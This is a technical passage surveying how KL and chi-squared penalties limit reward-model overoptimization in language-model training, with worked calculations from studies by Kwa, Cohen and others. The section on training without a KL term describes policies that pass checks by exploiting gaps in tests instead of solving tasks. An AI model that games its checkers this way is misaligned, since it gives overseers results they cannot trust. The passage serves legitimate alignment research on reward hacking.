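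The paper also examined the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one with a Starling score about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but its log probability under the chat model was −1,340. Producing that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

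This is fairly good news about those two models, although it concerns the tail of the whole score and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. It does not explain Gao and colleagues' results, because light-tailed, independent errors would not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, so the features a proxy overrates also make responses worse.

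### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

The penalty also relies on a good reference policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference that imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction. In a new situation, such an imitator must allow for many continuations, including some that those people would never choose.

Suppose people would never be bold in a new situation, but the imitator would be bold 5% of the time. An agent trained on reading 1 with β = 1 is then bold about 96% of the time. Its KL divergence from the imitator is about 2.7 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Training an imitator makes KL(people||imitator) small, but that does not limit KL(agent||people), even when KL(agent||imitator) is also small.

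In an earlier example, an overconfident reference policy stopped the agent from following a correct reward. A properly uncertain reference avoids that failure but gives a wrong reward more influence. When nobody knows what the people would do, the designer cannot remove both risks by adjusting the imitator's confidence.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to an agent's whole lifetime. Their imitator gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can describe. A fairly short program can describe the hypothesis "People behave normally until event E and then maximize this reward" if E and the reward are simple. If E has never happened, no past data count against this hypothesis. If the imitator gives it a weight of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, then an agent that waits for E and then maximizes the reward has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 20 log 2, or about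 13.9 nats. The total does not keep growing because, after a few such actions, the imitator assigns a high probability to further ones.

More training data barely helps. It makes some events familiar, but other simple events will still never have happened, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget can grow no faster than that complexity, so even a modest budget over a long-lived agent's lifetime might permit a policy that nearly maximizes a wrong reward.

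The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. As a practical check, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. Mixtral tended to give simple behaviours non-negligible probability, and the trained agent exploited this. The researchers call the result bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that the experiment does not test their claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

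The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything people might do. With that imitator as the reference, the penalty excludes actions that the people it imitates might not take. The formal results are favourable, but this imitator is also too complex to compute, and nobody has a practical version to test.

### Changing the cost function

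Clipping the reward to a fixed range is the simplest fix for heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues note that it would prevent the failure they describe. But clipping introduces a new error if the true stakes have a heavy tail. For example, a trading agent would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range.

Another repair keeps the reward and replaces the KL penalty with the chi-squared penalty from the reward game, (β/2) Σ (π(a) − π0(a))²/π0(a). This penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 times x, so it rises from 100,000 at x = 1,000 to a million at x = 10,000, while the KL divergence falls. The best policy also favors high-reward responses less strongly. At β = 1, a reward 10 above average raises a response's odds relative to an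 average one by a factor of about 22,000 under the KL penalty, but only 11 under the chi-squared penalty, provided no reward is low enough to make a probability negative.

The protection follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Moving from π0 to π can raise the average error by at most

√( Var_π0(error) × χ²(π||π0) ),

where χ² is the sum in the penalty without the factor β/2. The bound requires only a finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors, but not all of them. If the reference probability of an error x is x^(−1.5), the chi-squared divergence in the example also goes to zero.

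Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan apply the penalty to occupancy, meaning how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Kwa and colleagues credit them with showing that a KL penalty on action choices alone can be ineffective. Suppose the reference policy enters a room once in 1,000 runs. An agent that always enters and then behaves exactly like the reference for 1,000 steps has a total action divergence of 6.9 nats, or about 0.007 per step. But it spends nearly all its time where the reference almost never goes, so the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies is close to 1,000.

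This approach suits a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward then has a standard deviation of 0.6, and a policy with proxy reward g has a true reward of at least

(g − 0.6 √χ²) / 0.8.

A proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 when the chi-squared divergence is 1, but at a divergence of 4 the lower bound falls to −0.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The designer has to estimate the correlation, which requires some measurements of true reward under the reference policy but none under the new one.

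Huang and co-authors make a similar change to direct preference optimization, whose implied reward is β log z, with z = π/π0. They add the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so the implied reward becomes β(z + log z). In the earlier example, a learned reward difference of 2 at β = 1 raised the odds by a factor of 7.4. With the new method, the factor is about 2.2 if the other answer's z stays at 1. The change therefore weakens the effect of correct preferences as well as mistaken ones.

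The case for these penalties is strongest if reward errors have tails heavy enough to defeat the KL penalty, but the two models that Kwa and colleagues examined showed little sign of this. Neither penalty detects when the proxy overrates a common habit, such as writing lists. Increasing the share of responses that contain lists from 8% to 50% gives a chi-squared divergence of only about 2.4.

In other methods, Nature reweights the preference comparisons to raise the average training loss, with a penalty of θ per unit of relative entropy. By the variational formula, the model then minimizes θ log E[exp(loss/θ)]. If nine comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 3, Nature at θ = 1 raises the weight of the tenth from 10% to about 65%. The extra weight helps if the tenth comparison represents a rare but important case, but it magnifies the mistake if an annotator pressed the wrong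 button. Reversing the sign of θ cuts the weight to under 1%, which protects against mislabelled pairs but also discounts unusual pairs that are correct.

Nature can instead choose among all the rewards that fit the comparisons reasonably well. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and co-authors in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail while a pessimistic policy succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such methods account only for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons. These methods treat the model's internal representation of the text as fixed, although differences in pretraining caused much of the disagreement among reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

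A cautious ensemble offers some protection against heavy tails. If four reward models score a response 0 and a fifth scores it 1,000, the average is 200, but the multiplier rule at θ = 1 gives about 0.22. This works only if the other models do not make the same mistake. An extremely low score causes the reverse problem because it can dominate the exponential average. For such cases, Hahami and colleagues suggest averaging only the worst few percent of scores.

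### Training without a KL term

Many recent training runs reward a language model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests. Developers often use a very weak KL penalty in these runs, or none, on the grounds that the checker is more reliable than the reference policy. If the checker is right, the penalty only preserves the reference policy's failures. For example, if the reference solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the best regularized policy solves it 0.3% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

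A reward of 0 or 1 also cannot have a heavy-tailed error, so the failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not arise. But a policy can still earn the full reward without doing the task, for example by exploiting a gap in the tests. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1% of the time and exploits the gap 0.1% of the time, and the checker accepts both. The regularized policy keeps this 10-to-1 ratio at every β. As β goes to zero, it solves the problem about 91% of the time and exploits the gap the other 9%. On a harder problem, where the reference finds a solution 0.01% of the time and exploits the gap 0.1% of the time, the policy approaches about 9% solutions and 91% exploits.

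With no penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, and the details of training determine how often the agent cheats. Training still starts from the reference policy, usually changes it in limited steps and stops at some point, so the final policy depends partly on the reference. These limits don't come from a stated belief about the reward, and longer training weakens them.

The success of this kind of training is good evidence that a KL penalty is unnecessary when the reward is right, but weak evidence that it is unnecessary when the reward is learned from human preferences. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a small penalty still helped after the ensemble had removed some of the errors.

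### Which errors the guarantee covers

In the notation of the reward game, the error Δr is the proxy reward minus the true one. Brekelmans and colleagues' guarantee covers it if E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] is at most 1. This condition is stricter than it looks. Gao and colleagues shift their reward models so that the starting policy averages zero under each one, which makes the average of Δr zero too. Jensen's inequality then gives

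E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] ≥ exp( E_π0[Δr]/β ) = 1,

with equality only if the proxy is right about everything the reference policy does. After this adjustment, no actual error on those responses is inside the set at any β.

The weaker guarantee is more useful for real errors. It is the regularized value minus k, where k = β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)]. The table gives k for several errors, computed without first shifting the rewards.

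| Error in the proxy | k at β = 1 | k at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite error, only on responses the reference never gives | 0 | 0 |
| Underrates 8% of responses by 2 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Overrates one response in a million by 10 | 0.02 | 3.09 |
| Overrates 8% of responses by 2 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Normal error with standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Heavy-tailed overrating | Infinite | Infinite |

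The first two errors are inside the set because their k is not above zero. The others are outside it, though the third is harmless at β = 1. The penalty holds back an overrating only if the overrating is well below the earlier limit, β log(1/f), where f is the probability that the reference policy gives one of the affected responses. If f is one in a million, the limit is about 13.8 at β = 1 and 6.9 at β = 0.5, so an error of 10 is below the limit at β = 1 but above it at β = 0.5. If f is 8%, the limit at β = 1 is only about 2.5. The KL penalty is therefore most useful against moderate errors on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. It protects much less against the overrating of responses that the policy already gives often, such as lists or long summaries.
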